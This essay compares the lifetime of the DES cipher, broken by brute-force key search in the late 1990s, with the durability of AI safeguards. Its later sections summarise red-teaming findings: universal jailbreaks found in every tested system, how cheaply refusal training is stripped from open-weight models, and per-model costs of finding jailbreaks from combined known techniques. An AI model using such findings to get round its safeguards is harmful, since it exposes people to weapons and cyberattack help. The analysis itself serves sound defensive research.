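# The fall of DES as a precedent for how long AI safeguards last

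## DES, AI safeguards and the question of how long they last

In 1977 the United States government adopted the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a method of scrambling computer data, to protect sensitive but unclassified information. It became the world's most widely used encryption method, especially in banking. In 1997 volunteers working over the internet recovered the key to a DES message by trying one key after another. The government approved a successor, the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), in 2001 and withdrew DES in 2005.

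AI developers now depend on safeguards such as filters that block dangerous requests and hidden marks in generated pictures. Nobody knows how long these will remain effective. DES is a natural precedent because its whole history, from adoption to withdrawal, is on the public record. It is less clear whether it is a good precedent, since a cipher and a language model have very little in common.

### Ciphers, keys and federal standards

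A cipher is a fixed method for turning readable data into unreadable data and back again. A key is a secret value that the cipher uses, so the same message produces different results with different keys. For example, a simple cipher replaces each letter of a message with the letter a certain number of places further along the alphabet, and the key is the number of places. Anyone who knows the method can read the message by trying all 25 shifts. Cryptographers call this exhaustive key search, and the defence against it is to have far more keys than anyone can try.

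DES encrypted data in 64-bit blocks, putting each block through 16 rounds of substitution and rearrangement controlled by a 56-bit key. The sender and receiver shared this key, and the algorithm was public. There were 2<sup>56</sup> possible keys, about 72 quadrillion. In the official text of the standard, *Data Encryption Standard* (1977), the National Bureau of Standards judged it extremely unlikely that an outsider would find a particular key among so many "in typical threat environments", but added that this might change as technology advanced.

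That openness was deliberate. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025) traces the idea behind it to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who wrote in 1883 that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy steals the system. Owners can quickly replace a leaked key, but a new key doesn't help when the cipher itself is broken, and every device that runs it needs replacing.

A federal information processing standard is a technical specification for the computer systems of US government agencies. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), called the National Bureau of Standards until 1988, develops these standards, and the Secretary of Commerce approves them. According to NIST's *Compliance FAQs*, the institute develops them when there is no acceptable industry standard, and many private firms follow them voluntarily.

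William Burr recounts in NIST's *Data Encryption Standard*, a retrospective from about 2000, that until the early 1970s encryption was largely confined to military and intelligence organisations, which kept their methods secret. Few people in companies or universities knew the subject. The National Bureau of Standards invited designs in 1973, received none that met its criteria, asked again in 1974 and got one from IBM, which had been developing ciphers mainly for financial customers. Federal agencies had to use the resulting standard only where an official had decided that unclassified data needed encryption, but the American National Standards Institute, a private body, also adopted the algorithm in 1981, and banks built their security around it.

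### Twenty years to a public break

| Date | Event | Time since adoption |
|---|---|---|
| 15 January 1977 | The bureau issues DES as a federal standard | – |
| June 1997 | Volunteers recover a DES key in public for the first time | 20 years 5 months |
| November 2001 | The government approves AES | 24 years 10 months |
| 19 May 2005 | NIST announces the withdrawal of DES | 28 years 4 months |

DES was in use for twenty years before anyone broke it in public, and it was withdrawn just under eight years after that. The people responsible for the standard had expected it to last less time, and Burr gives the original estimate of its lifetime as 15 years. Many people think DES fell within a few years of its adoption, because critics were already warning in the 1970s that 56 bits were too few, and it is easy to confuse the warning with the break.

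Twenty years is the time to the first publicly announced break. *A Brute Force Search of DES Keyspace* (Curtin and Dolske, 1998), an account of the project by two people who helped lead it, mentions a fairly widespread belief that government intelligence agencies could already find DES keys efficiently. If that belief was right, DES protected its users against the best-funded attackers for less than twenty years, and nobody outside those agencies can say how much less.

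The twenty years are also impressive because so many people spent them attacking the cipher. DES was the first serious public target for academic cryptographers, and a large share of the open research of the 1970s and 1980s dealt with it. NIST still described the design as remarkably resistant to mathematical attack. DES fell because it had too few keys, and computers became cheap enough to try them all. Surviving public scrutiny is much better evidence of a design's strength than surviving when nobody has been able to study it. Burr contrasts DES with ciphers that companies designed in secret for products such as digital mobile phones and video disc players. Leaks or reverse engineering exposed many of these algorithms, and the systems turned out to be insecure when they were already in wide use.

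### Safeguards on AI systems

The AI systems that matter most here are large language models, the programs behind chatbots. They produce text using patterns learned from enormous amounts of training data and stored as billions of numbers, called parameters or weights. A model's ability to explain chemistry is useful to students, but also to someone who wants to poison people.

A safeguard is a technical measure meant to stop people from misusing an AI system or passing off its output as human work. Developers can build one into the model through refusal training, which teaches the model to decline harmful requests, typically by training it on examples of such requests together with the responses they want. After this training, the model turns down a plain request for bomb-making instructions. Developers can also add a safeguard outside the model, such as a classifier. This is another model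 that screens requests, answers or internal activations (the numbers that pass through a network while it works) and blocks those it classifies as harmful. It might cut off an answer about growing a dangerous virus before the user sees it.

A watermark, by contrast, is a hidden statistical signal in generated text, images or audio that a detector can find. A newspaper's picture desk could use the detector to check whether a supposed photograph of a riot came from a particular image generator.

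A jailbreak is a way of getting a model to answer requests that its safeguards, such as refusal training or a classifier, should block. For example, a user might get bomb-making instructions by disguising the request. A universal jailbreak works on most harmful requests in a domain. Developers look for these weaknesses through red-teaming, in which people attack a system with its owner's consent. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, does this with leading AI companies, with its staff posing as attackers. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, the institute says it has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested.

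A developer's ability to respond to such a discovery depends heavily on where the model runs. A hosted model, such as a chatbot that people use through a website, runs on its developer's servers, so the developer can change its safeguards at any time. An open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama, can be downloaded, run and altered by anyone. The UK AI Security Institute notes that people can cheaply remove an open-weight model's refusal behaviour and switch off any classifier that comes with it. The developer cannot repair copies that run on other people's machines.

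DES, a trained classifier and a watermarking scheme are all fixed techniques, which protect only as long as their design stays unbroken. Suspending the account of a customer who keeps asking about explosives is not, because it relies on the judgement of staff, who can change their approach from case to case.

The distinction between a technique and its key is clearer for ciphers than for AI safeguards. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) applies Kerckhoffs's rule to machine learning, which means a defender should assume that the attacker knows how the defence works. The defender may keep a small secret, provided it is easy to replace and attackers cannot extract it by querying the system. A DES key was a secret of this kind, but no part of a classifier so clearly qualifies. Retraining a classifier takes far more work than picking a new 56-bit number,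 and an attacker can learn something about which requests it blocks from each one that it blocks or lets through. It is also not obvious whether a retrained classifier is a new technique or the old one with a new key. Someone who counts it as new will report much shorter lifetimes than someone who does not.

### How long until it breaks, and how long the harm goes on

The question of how long a safeguard lasts covers both how long the technique holds before someone breaks it and how long harm continues afterward.

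For DES, the answer to the first part of the question is twenty years, subject to the caution about intelligence agencies. The rest is harder to answer. The standard was withdrawn eight years after the break, but withdrawing a standard does not replace the equipment that uses it. About three years after the break, NIST still described the American financial industry as relying almost entirely on DES to encrypt its transactions. A new standard also could not protect old messages. Anyone who had recorded DES traffic in 1990 and kept it could decrypt it once searching for keys became affordable. Critics in the 1970s had foreseen both problems. They objected that encrypted data would stay sensitive for longer than the five years between official reviews, and that DES would be very hard to change once it was widely used.

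A single figure for a safeguard's "lifetime" would hide important information, because a safeguard can take a long time to break and still do badly on how long the system stays exposed afterwards. Suppose that someone breaks the classifier on a hosted chatbot after a week and the developer repairs it the next day, while the refusal training of an open-weight model holds for a year. The refusal training lasted about fifty times longer than the classifier. But the chatbot was exposed for only one day, while every downloaded copy of the open-weight model stays exposed for as long as anybody keeps it.

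### Earlier comparisons with cryptography and computer security

Researchers were comparing machine-learning defences with cryptography well before chatbots became popular. At the time they were studying adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model fail, such as a picture that a program mislabels because of changes too slight for a person to notice. Evans (2018), *Is "adversarial examples" an Adversarial Example?*, a keynote talk by a computer scientist at the University of Virginia, compared the standards of proof in cryptography, system security and this new field. Carlini (2019) credited Evans for the comparison and, in a talk, put rough numbers on it. Cryptographers expect an attack on a good cipher to succeed with a probability of 2<sup>-128</sup>, and they call the cipher broken if someone raises that to 2<sup>-127</sup>, even though the attack would still be hopeless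 in practice. In machine learning, a defence that stopped half of all attacks was respectable, and "broken" meant that every attack succeeded. Carlini said of the field, "We are crypto pre-Shannon", referring to Claude Shannon, who gave cryptography its mathematical theory in the 1940s.

The numbers are a joke with a serious point, which is that any comparison of lifetimes depends on what "broken" means. By cryptographers' strict standard, DES was broken in the early 1990s, when Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published an attack that needed less work than trying every key, though it required an unrealistic amount of specially chosen data. The twenty-year figure uses the looser, practical standard, under which a cipher is broken when somebody recovers a key. The practical standard should also apply to AI safeguards, since a jailbreak is by definition a practical break.

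Three years after the "pre-Shannon" remark, Carlini (2022) was no more optimistic. Cryptographers had taken less than six years to arrive at AES, which he called "basically perfect", while his own field had worked for longer and was still publishing defences that undergraduates could break.

The fullest attempt to draw lessons for the safeguards on language models is a position paper from Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal. In *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?*, Williams-King, Le and colleagues (2025) discuss fine-tuning, the training that developers give a model after its main training, which includes refusal training. They argue that it has become an arms race like those in computer security, in which attackers find a jailbreak, developers patch that one, and similar ones remain. They argue that defenders cannot stay ahead when a new attack takes far fewer resources than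 a new defence. They also object that developers add safety only after building a model, much as engineers tried to add security to an internet not designed for it. They predict that attackers will keep winning until developers adopt more principled defences, ideally with mathematical guarantees.

The paper relies on analogy and examples, with little measurement of its own, and it covers separate classifiers much less than training. Some of its examples are still informative. In one, a simple and widely known jailbreak kept working on OpenAI's leading models for 22 months, from September 2022 to July 2024. OpenAI hosted these models and could have changed them at any time, so being able to repair a safeguard quickly does not guarantee a quick repair. The one-day fix in the chatbot example is therefore optimistic.

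Williams-King and colleagues draw their history from software and networks and say little about ciphers. Their main parallel is memory corruption, a class of programming error that lets an attacker overwrite parts of a computer's memory. Programmers have patched such errors for decades, yet they still make up about 70 per cent of reported vulnerabilities. A single patch may achieve little, and the underlying weakness remains until people move to programming languages that rule the error out. DES, by contrast, was a single design that needed no patches, stayed in service for a long time, and was then replaced by a cipher that has held up. If AI safeguards follow the software pattern, we should expect them to have short lifetimes and need endless repairs. Under the cipher pattern they could last for decades, but only if attacks are very expensive to begin with.

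## How the falling cost of key search broke DES

If a safeguard follows the cipher pattern, its lifetime depends on how expensive an attack is at the start and how fast that expense falls. Anyone can work out both for DES, because exhaustive key search was the only attack that threatened it in practice. The key stayed at 56 bits for as long as the standard was in force, while computing became thousands of times cheaper.

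### Trying every key

A bit is a 0 or a 1, so a 56-bit key has 2<sup>56</sup> possible values, or about 7.2 × 10<sup>16</sup>. Each additional bit doubles that number, so eight more bits would have made the search 256 times as long. A 128-bit key would have made it about 5 × 10<sup>21</sup> times as long, an increase that no fall in the price of computers was going to offset.

To search for a key, an attacker needs one 64-bit block of readable text and its encrypted form. Dennis Branstad of the National Bureau of Standards describes the steps in the bureau's *Report of the Workshop on Estimation of Significant Advances in Computer Technology* (1976). A machine encrypts the readable block with the first key and compares the result with the known encrypted block. If they differ, it tries the next key, and if they match, it tests the key on a second pair of blocks to check whether the match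 was a coincidence. On average, the machine finds the right key halfway through the search, after 2<sup>55</sup> attempts.

The bureau's own test device took 8 microseconds to encrypt a block, and at roughly that speed it would have needed about 17,000 years to try every key. But the keys can be divided evenly among many machines, so a million machines could finish in a millionth of the time. The security of DES therefore depended on how much a million fast chips would cost.

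### The dispute over 56 bits

Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, two cryptographers at Stanford University, started asking that question when the bureau published the proposed cipher in March 1975. In *Foreword to Cracking DES*, Diffie (1998) recalls a first estimate of $650 million for a machine that would find a key in a week. Their final estimate was $20 million for a machine that would take a day. *The Data Encryption Standard* (Smid and Branstad, 1988), a history by two of the bureau's staff, quotes an October 1975 letter in which Hellman told the bureau that DES was probably safe from companies but possibly "extremely vulnerable to attack by an intelligence organization". Diffie and Hellman published the full argument in June 1977.

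Their machine had a million chips, each testing a million keys a second. At 10<sup>12</sup> keys a second, it would try every key in 20 hours and find the right one in 10 hours on average. They put the cost at about $5,000 per key found, which is $20 million spread over a little under five years of continuous use. They expected that cost to fall to perhaps $50 within ten years.

The bureau responded with a two-day workshop in August 1976, where Diffie presented the design to engineers from chip makers, computer companies and government agencies. Nobody disputed his arithmetic, but many questioned his assumptions about the chips. Chips then on sale would take 40 microseconds to test a key, rather than the one microsecond the design assumed. A Motorola engineer thought only one company could supply enough of the faster chips, and not for another four or five years. He expected them to cost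 closer to $100 each than $10. The participants estimated that a million-chip machine would cost $72 million and need 12 megawatts of power including cooling, whereas Diffie had estimated 0.4 megawatts for the machine. They gave it a 10 to 20 per cent chance of working by 1990. The workshop concluded that a machine able to search all the keys in about a day would cost several tens of millions of dollars and could not be running before 1990.

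One of the cheaper designs on the workshop's list was a machine that would search all the keys in three months. The engineers thought somebody could have it by 1982 for $13.5 million, and they gave it a 60 per cent chance of success. Three months per key is too slow for reading everyday bank traffic but fast enough for a secret that matters for ten years. The design deserved more attention, but the executive summary mentioned only the one-day machine.

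There were practical reasons for staying at 56 bits. Several engineers at the workshop said that the algorithm already needed about as large a chip as manufacturers could produce, and that a longer key might delay the standard by a year or two. According to Smid and Branstad, people also worried that any change in the key length would stop companies exporting DES equipment. The likely users and sellers considered 56 bits adequate for 10 to 15 years. Smid and Branstad still defended the choice in 1988, arguing that an attacker could get into most systems some other way for much less than the tens of millions of dollars needed to break DES. Their argument is good for a typical bank with careless staff, but weaker for an organisation that has already dealt with its other weaknesses.

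Diffie and Hellman wanted a key of 128 to 256 bits. Diffie told the workshop that only about a fifth of the circuitry depended on the key, so a longer key need not make the chip much bigger. The two also argued that 56 bits was close to a threshold. Even intelligence agencies apparently could not afford to search for a 64-bit key, while almost any organisation of reasonable size could afford to search for a 48-bit one. By their figures, a machine that could search all 48-bit keys in a day would have cost about $78,000. A declassified history by the US National Security Agency (NSA) records that the NSA tried to persuade IBM to cut the key from 64 bits to 48, and that they compromised on 56.

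Diffie also said at the workshop that somebody might build a very powerful computer for a legitimate purpose and then divert it to breaking DES. He thought this unlikely within 10 years but a real possibility within 25. A little under 21 years later, volunteers broke DES with ordinary office and home computers.

Much of the disagreement was about how long the standard would have to last. The users' figure of 10 to 15 years was reasonable, and no public evidence contradicts it. But DES stayed in force for 28 years, through official reviews every five years, and as the critics had expected, people found it hard to give up. Smid and Branstad report that users and vendors generally agreed the key could have been longer "at little additional cost". Because the defenders conceded this, the case for 56 bits rests on a possible delay and on export rules, and has little to do with security.

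### Machines on paper

Other cryptographers soon made their own estimates, some much too high or too low. Robert Jueneman, who worked for a satellite communications company, predicted in 1981 that by 1985 a $500,000 machine would be able to find a DES key every hour. As far as the public record shows, nobody came near this until well into the 1990s.

The most convincing design came from Wiener, a telecommunications engineer at Bell-Northern Research in Canada. His *Efficient DES Key Search* (1993) described a $1 million machine that would find a key in 3.5 hours on average. He used only parts and methods that were already routine in the industry, so that nobody could accuse him of guessing about future technology, and he designed the chip down to its individual logic gates. It had separate circuitry for each of the 16 rounds of DES, so it could work on 16 keys at once and finish one every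 clock cycle. Each chip would test 50 million keys a second and cost $10.50 to make, and the full machine would hold 57,600 of them. Development would cost another $500,000 and take three people about ten months. Diffie recalled with some amusement Wiener's remark that a director at the company could have hidden the whole project in a departmental budget.

Only part of the improvement came from faster chips. Earlier estimates had put the average search time for $1 million of hardware at nine days in 1995 and 43 hours in 2000. Wiener's design used 1993 technology but, through better engineering, was 12 times faster than the estimate for 2000. Forecasts of a cipher's life based only on chip prices will miss improvements of this kind, which nearly always favour the attacker because the cipher stays the same while people find better ways to attack it.

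In January 1996, Blaze, Diffie and colleagues (1996) estimated in *Minimal Key Lengths for Symmetric Ciphers to Provide Adequate Commercial Security* how long attackers with different budgets would need to find a DES key. A small business with $10,000 would need 556 days, using off-the-shelf programmable chips. A company department with $300,000 would need 19 days with the same chips, or three hours with custom chips. An attacker with $10 million could find a key every six minutes, and an intelligence agency with $300 million could find one every 12 seconds. The seven cryptographers pointed out that $300 million was less than the United States had spent on a ship to salvage a single Russian submarine.

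They recommended keys of at least 75 bits for data that needed protection immediately, and 90 bits for new systems whose data had to stay secret for 20 years. The difference comes from Moore's law, which they took to mean that the computing power available for a given price doubles every 18 months. Each doubling offsets one bit of key length, and 20 years contain a little over 13 doublings, which they rounded up to 14. Running the same calculation backwards, they found that 75 bits corresponded to 61 bits in 1975. By their standard, DES was five bits short when the bureau proposed it. Five more bits would have multiplied the cost of the $20 million machine by 32.

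Encrypting with a 128-bit key also took little more computing than encrypting with a 40-bit key, so Blaze and colleagues saw no economic reason to choose a weaker cipher for less sensitive data. Each extra bit added almost nothing to the user's computing but doubled the attacker's cost of searching every key. Few defences give the defender such a large advantage. Unfortunately, the designers of DES could lengthen the key only before the standard was issued, because every device that used DES had the key length built in.

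### Two mathematical attacks that changed little

While engineers were pricing chips, mathematicians found two shortcuts for recovering a DES key. Biham and Shamir's attack used differential cryptanalysis, in which the attacker obtains encryptions of pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and studies how the differences pass through the cipher. Certain patterns occur more often than they would by chance, and these reveal parts of the key. Mitsuru Matsui's linear cryptanalysis uses simple equations linking bits of the message, the encrypted text and the key. The equations hold slightly more or less than half the time, and with enough data the attacker can use this bias to find the key.

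Wiener wrote that each attack needed 2<sup>47</sup> (about 140 trillion) blocks of data, all encrypted under one key. For the differential attack, the attacker also had to choose what the victim encrypted. Smid and Branstad reported that the fastest approved DES chips of 1988 handled 45 million bits a second. At that speed, one chip would have needed more than six years of continuous work to encrypt the attacker's messages. Exhaustive search needs only one or two blocks. Matsui carried out a version of his attack in 1994, but on data he had generated for the purpose. Wiener concluded that both methods would stay "of only theoretical interest" unless somebody greatly reduced the data they required, and no such reduction played any part in the fall of DES.

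The designers had prepared for the first attack, differential cryptanalysis. DES relies on eight substitution tables, and critics in the 1970s suspected that the tables hid a trap door, a secret weakness that would let the people who chose them read everyone's messages. The Senate Intelligence Committee reported that a workshop on the mathematics of DES had found the algorithm sound, but that some participants were uneasy because IBM would not disclose all its design criteria, which IBM said was because the NSA had asked it to keep certain sensitive findings private. In the 1990s, Coppersmith disclosed the reason in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*. The IBM team had known about differential cryptanalysis in the 1970s, well over a decade before anyone published it, and had built in protection from the beginning, which is why the attack needs more than 10<sup>15</sup>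 bytes of chosen text.

The part of DES that people suspected most was therefore stronger than outsiders realised. DES failed because its key was too short, a weakness anyone could assess with simple arithmetic.

### Four searches in public

RSA Security, an American company that sold encryption products, wanted to show that DES's 56-bit keys were too short. It published messages encrypted with DES and offered prizes to whoever recovered the keys. Contestants won four of these contests in two years.

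| Date | Searchers | Time | Share of keys tried | Average keys per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 1997 | DESCHALL volunteers | 96 days | 25% | 2.2 billion |
| February 1998 | distributed.net volunteers | 39 days | 85% | 18 billion |
| July 1998 | Electronic Frontier Foundation | 56 hours | 25% | 90 billion |
| January 1999 | The foundation and distributed.net together | 22 hours 15 minutes | – | – |

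The search times alone are misleading, because finding the right key early is a matter of luck. Diffie points out that the first group found its key after trying only a quarter of the possibilities, while the second had to try 85 per cent. The second group therefore tried keys more than eight times as fast as the first, though it found the right one only about two and a half times as fast.

The first two groups used the spare time of ordinary computers scattered around the internet, an approach from which experts had expected little. Wiener had calculated in 1993 that it would take 2,500 workstations to keep up with one of his chips. In January 1996, Blaze and colleagues listed a 56-bit search on borrowed computer time as "infeasible", and the DESCHALL volunteers completed one 17 months later. Wiener was right that general-purpose computers search for keys very inefficiently, but the volunteers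 did not have to buy the computers, and the internet had made it easy to recruit thousands of them. The forecasters had estimated the cost of the hardware carefully but gave too little thought to whether people would lend it for free.

A spy, however, could hardly ask thousands of strangers for help. Diffie says that anyone who wants to read other people's messages regularly needs a machine that can be kept out of sight. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a small American non-profit that campaigns for civil liberties online, built one for less than $250,000. It believed that US officials were greatly exaggerating how hard DES was to break, and wanted to prove it. The machine had 1,856 custom chips on 29 circuit boards in six cabinets, and an ordinary PC divided the keys among them. Rambus' *DES Key Search* gives the machine's speed as 90 billion keys a second.

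Luck also helped the machine find the key in 56 hours. According to Microsoft's *Symmetric Key Length*, it had tried about a quarter of the keys by then. A full search would have taken a little over nine days, and the average search about four and a half. Even those times were alarming for a cipher that protected most of the world's electronic banking. Diffie thought the only remaining questions were how cheaply people could extract DES keys and for what purposes.

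### How far out the 1977 estimate was

Doubling the money spent on a key-search machine buys twice as many chips and halves the search time, so the fair way to compare two machines is to multiply each one's cost by the number of days it takes to try every key. Diffie and Hellman's machine comes to $20 million × 0.83 days, or about 16.7 million dollar-days. The foundation's machine comes to $250,000 × 9.3 days, or about 2.3 million dollar-days.

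| Design | Cost | Time to try every key | Dollar-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffie and Hellman, 1977, on paper | $20 million | 20 hours | 16.7 million |
| Wiener, 1993, on paper | $1 million | 7 hours | 290,000 |
| Blaze and colleagues, 1996, on paper | $300,000 | 6 hours | 75,000 |
| Electronic Frontier Foundation, 1998, built | $250,000 | 9.3 days | 2.3 million |

The 1998 machine was thus about seven times cheaper than the 1977 estimate. Even so, the estimate was probably too low, because Moore's law predicts 14 doublings over those 21 years, which would cut the price by a factor of about 16,000. If anyone could really have built the $20 million machine in 1977, a machine of equal power should have cost little more than $1,000 by 1998.

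A sevenfold fall takes about four years under Moore's law. Counting back four years from the foundation's machine suggests that Diffie and Hellman's price became realistic in 1994, which makes their estimate 17 years early. This probably overstates their error, because the foundation built a single machine and ordered fewer than 2,000 chips, while Wiener's price for a chip assumed an order of at least 10,000. Counting back from Wiener's design instead gives about 1985, which makes the estimate eight years early. Adjusting for inflation would make both dates about two years earlier.

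Diffie and Hellman were too optimistic about what engineers could build in 1977, and the bureau's experts, who said 1990, were closer. The cost of finding a key also fell later than forecast. It was supposed to reach $50 around 1986, but it was the end of 1995 when Blaze and colleagues calculated a cost of $38 per key for custom chips, and that was still only on paper. The NSA, with its own chip designers and a secret budget, might have come much closer to the original forecast.

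An error of 8 to 17 years would have mattered a great deal to a company in 1977 that wanted to keep a secret for five years. DES was almost certainly good enough for that company, unless an intelligence agency wanted the secret. The error mattered much less to the people writing the standard. They were choosing a key length that bank equipment would use for decades, and even the later date fell well within the 28 years that DES stayed in force.

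### How many bits short DES had become

The security margin is the gap between what an attack costs and what an attacker can afford, and it shrinks every year for a cipher with a fixed key length. In *Selecting Cryptographic Key Sizes in Commercial Applications*, Lenstra and Verheul (1999) worked out how fast keys must grow to keep the margin constant. Lenstra worked for Citibank and Verheul for PricewaterhouseCoopers, and they wanted a method that companies could apply without guessing who might attack them.

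They started from the assumption that DES was adequate for commercial use until 1982, five years after its adoption, when its first official review was due. They then assumed that the computing power available for a dollar doubles every 18 months, and that attackers' budgets double every ten years, roughly in line with the American economy. For ciphers like DES, they expected no important mathematical progress. The first doubling uses up two-thirds of a bit a year and the second a tenth of a bit, so the number of bits needed in a given year is:

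bits needed = 56 + (year − 1982) × (2/3 + 1/10)

This reproduces their published table, in which they round up to whole bits and call for 66 bits in 1995 and 70 in 2000. For 1998 the sum is 56 + 16 × 0.767, or about 68.3 bits. DES was therefore just over 12 bits short when the foundation's machine found its key, or 13 after rounding up. Each extra bit doubles the work of a search, so an adequate cipher in 1998 would have taken almost 5,000 times as much work to search as DES did.

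Lenstra and Verheul took their assumed starting date from the timetable for reviewing DES, not from any measurement of attacks, and moving it by five years changes the result by nearly four bits. If the users of the 1970s were right that DES would be adequate for 10 to 15 years, it lasted until between 1987 and 1992, and by 1998 it was only about five to eight bits short. Blaze and colleagues chose their figure of 75 bits with the richest intelligence agencies in mind. Adjusting that figure to 1998 adds nearly two bits, which leaves DES about 21 bits short.

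The shortfall in these figures ranges from a factor of about 24 to a factor of nearly two million, and which figure applies depends mainly on which attacker the user fears. Even if 56 bits were enough until 1992, the assumption most favorable to DES, the key had been too short for five years when volunteers first found a DES key.

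## What it costs to break an AI safeguard

Anyone can state the shortfall of DES in bits, because every attacker faced the same task and its size was known. An AI safeguard has no key length to measure, so somebody has to attack it and record how much time or money the attack took. The UK AI Security Institute and FAR.AI, a non-profit research group, have both published such records. Their figures show that some systems are much better defended than others, but they are a poor basis for predicting how long any system's defences will last.

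### One bit of margin

Evans's comparison of cryptography and machine learning also covered system security, the protection of ordinary software and networks. Carlini gave figures for all three fields in *Lessons Learned from Evaluating the Robustness of Defenses to Adversarial Examples*.

| Field | Attacker's chance of success | Broken if the chance reaches | Bits lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptography | 2<sup>-128</sup> | 2<sup>-127</sup> | 1 |
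| System security | 2<sup>-32</sup> | 2<sup>-20</sup> | 12 |
| Machine learning | 2<sup>-1</sup> | 2<sup>0</sup> | 1 |

People who work on system security hope to limit an attacker's chance of success to one in four billion, and they abandon a defence when that chance reaches about one in a million. Each bit of security lost doubles the attacker's chance. A cipher with 128 bits of security and a machine-learning defence with only one both count as broken after losing a single bit, but the cipher still has 127 left.

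Before showing these numbers, Carlini put up a slide reading "The Year is 1997" and asked whether machine learning was where cryptography had been in the 1990s. He answered "Maybe not." The volunteers who broke DES in 1997 had to try about 18 quadrillion keys, so even a cipher at the end of its life was much harder to break than a defence that fails half the time. Carlini gave the same figures in a later talk, *Adversarially (non-)Robust Machine Learning*.

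These figures don't include the cost of each attempt. A defence that stops only half of all attempts would be adequate if each one cost a million dollars, so estimating a security margin requires both the odds of success and the cost per attempt.

### Ten minutes and seven hours

The UK AI Security Institute measures the effort needed to break a safeguard in expert red-teamers' working time. It had red-teamers search two leading systems, released six months apart, for a universal jailbreak that would get answers to requests about biological misuse. An expert broke the older system's safeguards in 10 minutes, using a weakness that was already public. Breaking the newer system's safeguards took more than seven hours and required developing a new jailbreak.

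The institute estimates the difference at about 40 times, a gain of just over five bits in half a year. DES could not gain any bits while the standard was in force. Any forecast that treats an AI safeguard like a fixed key will leave out the possibility that its margin can grow.

However, two tests are too few to establish a trend. The institute does not name the systems, which may come from different companies, and biological misuse is one of the most heavily defended domains. The institute found jailbreaks for other kinds of harmful request much more easily, sometimes in the same model, and basic jailbreaks that anyone can look up still worked on some recent systems. Tests of another pair of systems might have shown no progress.

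Seven hours is also not very long. At an assumed expert rate of $200 an hour, the price of a universal jailbreak rose from about $33 for 10 minutes of work to $1,400 for seven hours. But the institute expects that a novice would need far more time, and the 10 minutes exclude the work of discovering the weakness.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) presents findings from two years of testing, published on 18 December 2025. By then, the institute had found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, and these produced answers nearly as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards. So a small team of experts could break the safeguards on all of those systems.

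Safeguards do not automatically become stronger as models become more capable. The UK AI Security Institute compared models' scores on a difficult science exam with how often attacks from a public competition succeeded against them. It found an R² of 0.097, meaning that capability accounted for less than 10 per cent of the variation in robustness. A more capable model can even be easier to attack if the separate model that monitors it has not kept up. The institute thinks robustness depends mostly on how much effort a company puts into its defences. Cryptographers could extrapolate the price of chips from decades of data, but nobody can similarly extrapolate how much companies will spend on safeguards.

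### The price of a universal jailbreak

FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) measures cost in dollars. The researchers tested the flagship models of four companies in June and July 2026, using 360 harmful requests divided equally among five domains: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. They drew 1,000 random combinations from 67 known jailbreak techniques, and an experienced red-teamer chose another 500 by hand. They called a combination a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 75 per cent of the requests in any one domain.

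| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations | In 500 chosen by an expert | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | over $14,200, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | over $14,200, if one exists |

These counts can be roughly converted into bits. A random combination worked against Grok 4.5 about once in 16 tries, or four bits, and against Gemini 3.1 Pro about once in 56, or nearly six bits. When the expert chose the combinations, Grok's margin fell to less than half a bit and Gemini's to about one bit, which is also Carlini's figure for machine-learning defences in general.

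The dollar amounts are less certain than the ranking. FAR.AI got $58 and $278 by dividing what it spent on each model by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. A real attacker needs only one, and many of the 63 found for Grok may be variations on the same idea. Timm and colleagues therefore modelled an attacker who tries each combination on a few requests, drops the weak ones, and stops at the first that proves reliable. This attacker would pay between $102 and $206 for Grok, depending on the domain, and between $307 and $581 for Gemini. Those ranges exclude biology, where the random search found no universal jailbreak for either model.

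The estimated price of a jailbreak depends heavily on the method used to calculate it. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (FAR.AI, 2026) puts the price of a universal jailbreak that gets Grok to help with cyberattacks at $24, while the model of a single attacker puts it at $206. Grok's median price across the five domains ranges from about $120 to $925, depending on how carefully that attacker screens the combinations. By comparison, Diffie and the engineers who doubted him in 1976 differed by less than a factor of four on the price of a machine to break DES. The order of the AI models stayed the same under every setting that Timm and colleagues tried, so the leaderboard's ranking is more reliable than its prices.

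All the prices cover only fees for using the models and assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software, so somebody starting from nothing would pay more. The counts of successful jailbreaks are probably too low, because in a sample that people had checked, the automated graders missed about 24 per cent of the successes and wrongly counted only about 2 per cent of the failures as successes.

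These uncertainties hardly matter for Grok and Gemini, because almost anyone who wants a universal jailbreak can afford one, whether it costs $58 or $925. The security margin in most of the domains is effectively zero.

### What the $14,200 floor does not prove

The figure for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol comes from a search that found no working combination. By a statistical rule of thumb called the rule of three, if something never happens in *n* independent trials, one can be 95 per cent confident that its true rate is below about 3/*n*. After 1,000 failures, fewer than about 3 in 1,000 random combinations should work. An attacker drawing them at random would therefore need more than 330 tries on average, a margin of at least eight bits against this kind of search. FAR.AI used the same rule in its cost formula and got $14,200.

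FAR.AI gives the same floor for biology on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, because its search found nothing there either. The floor depends on how long FAR.AI searched. Under its formula, ten times as many failed attempts would have raised the floor to about $142,000 for the same models.

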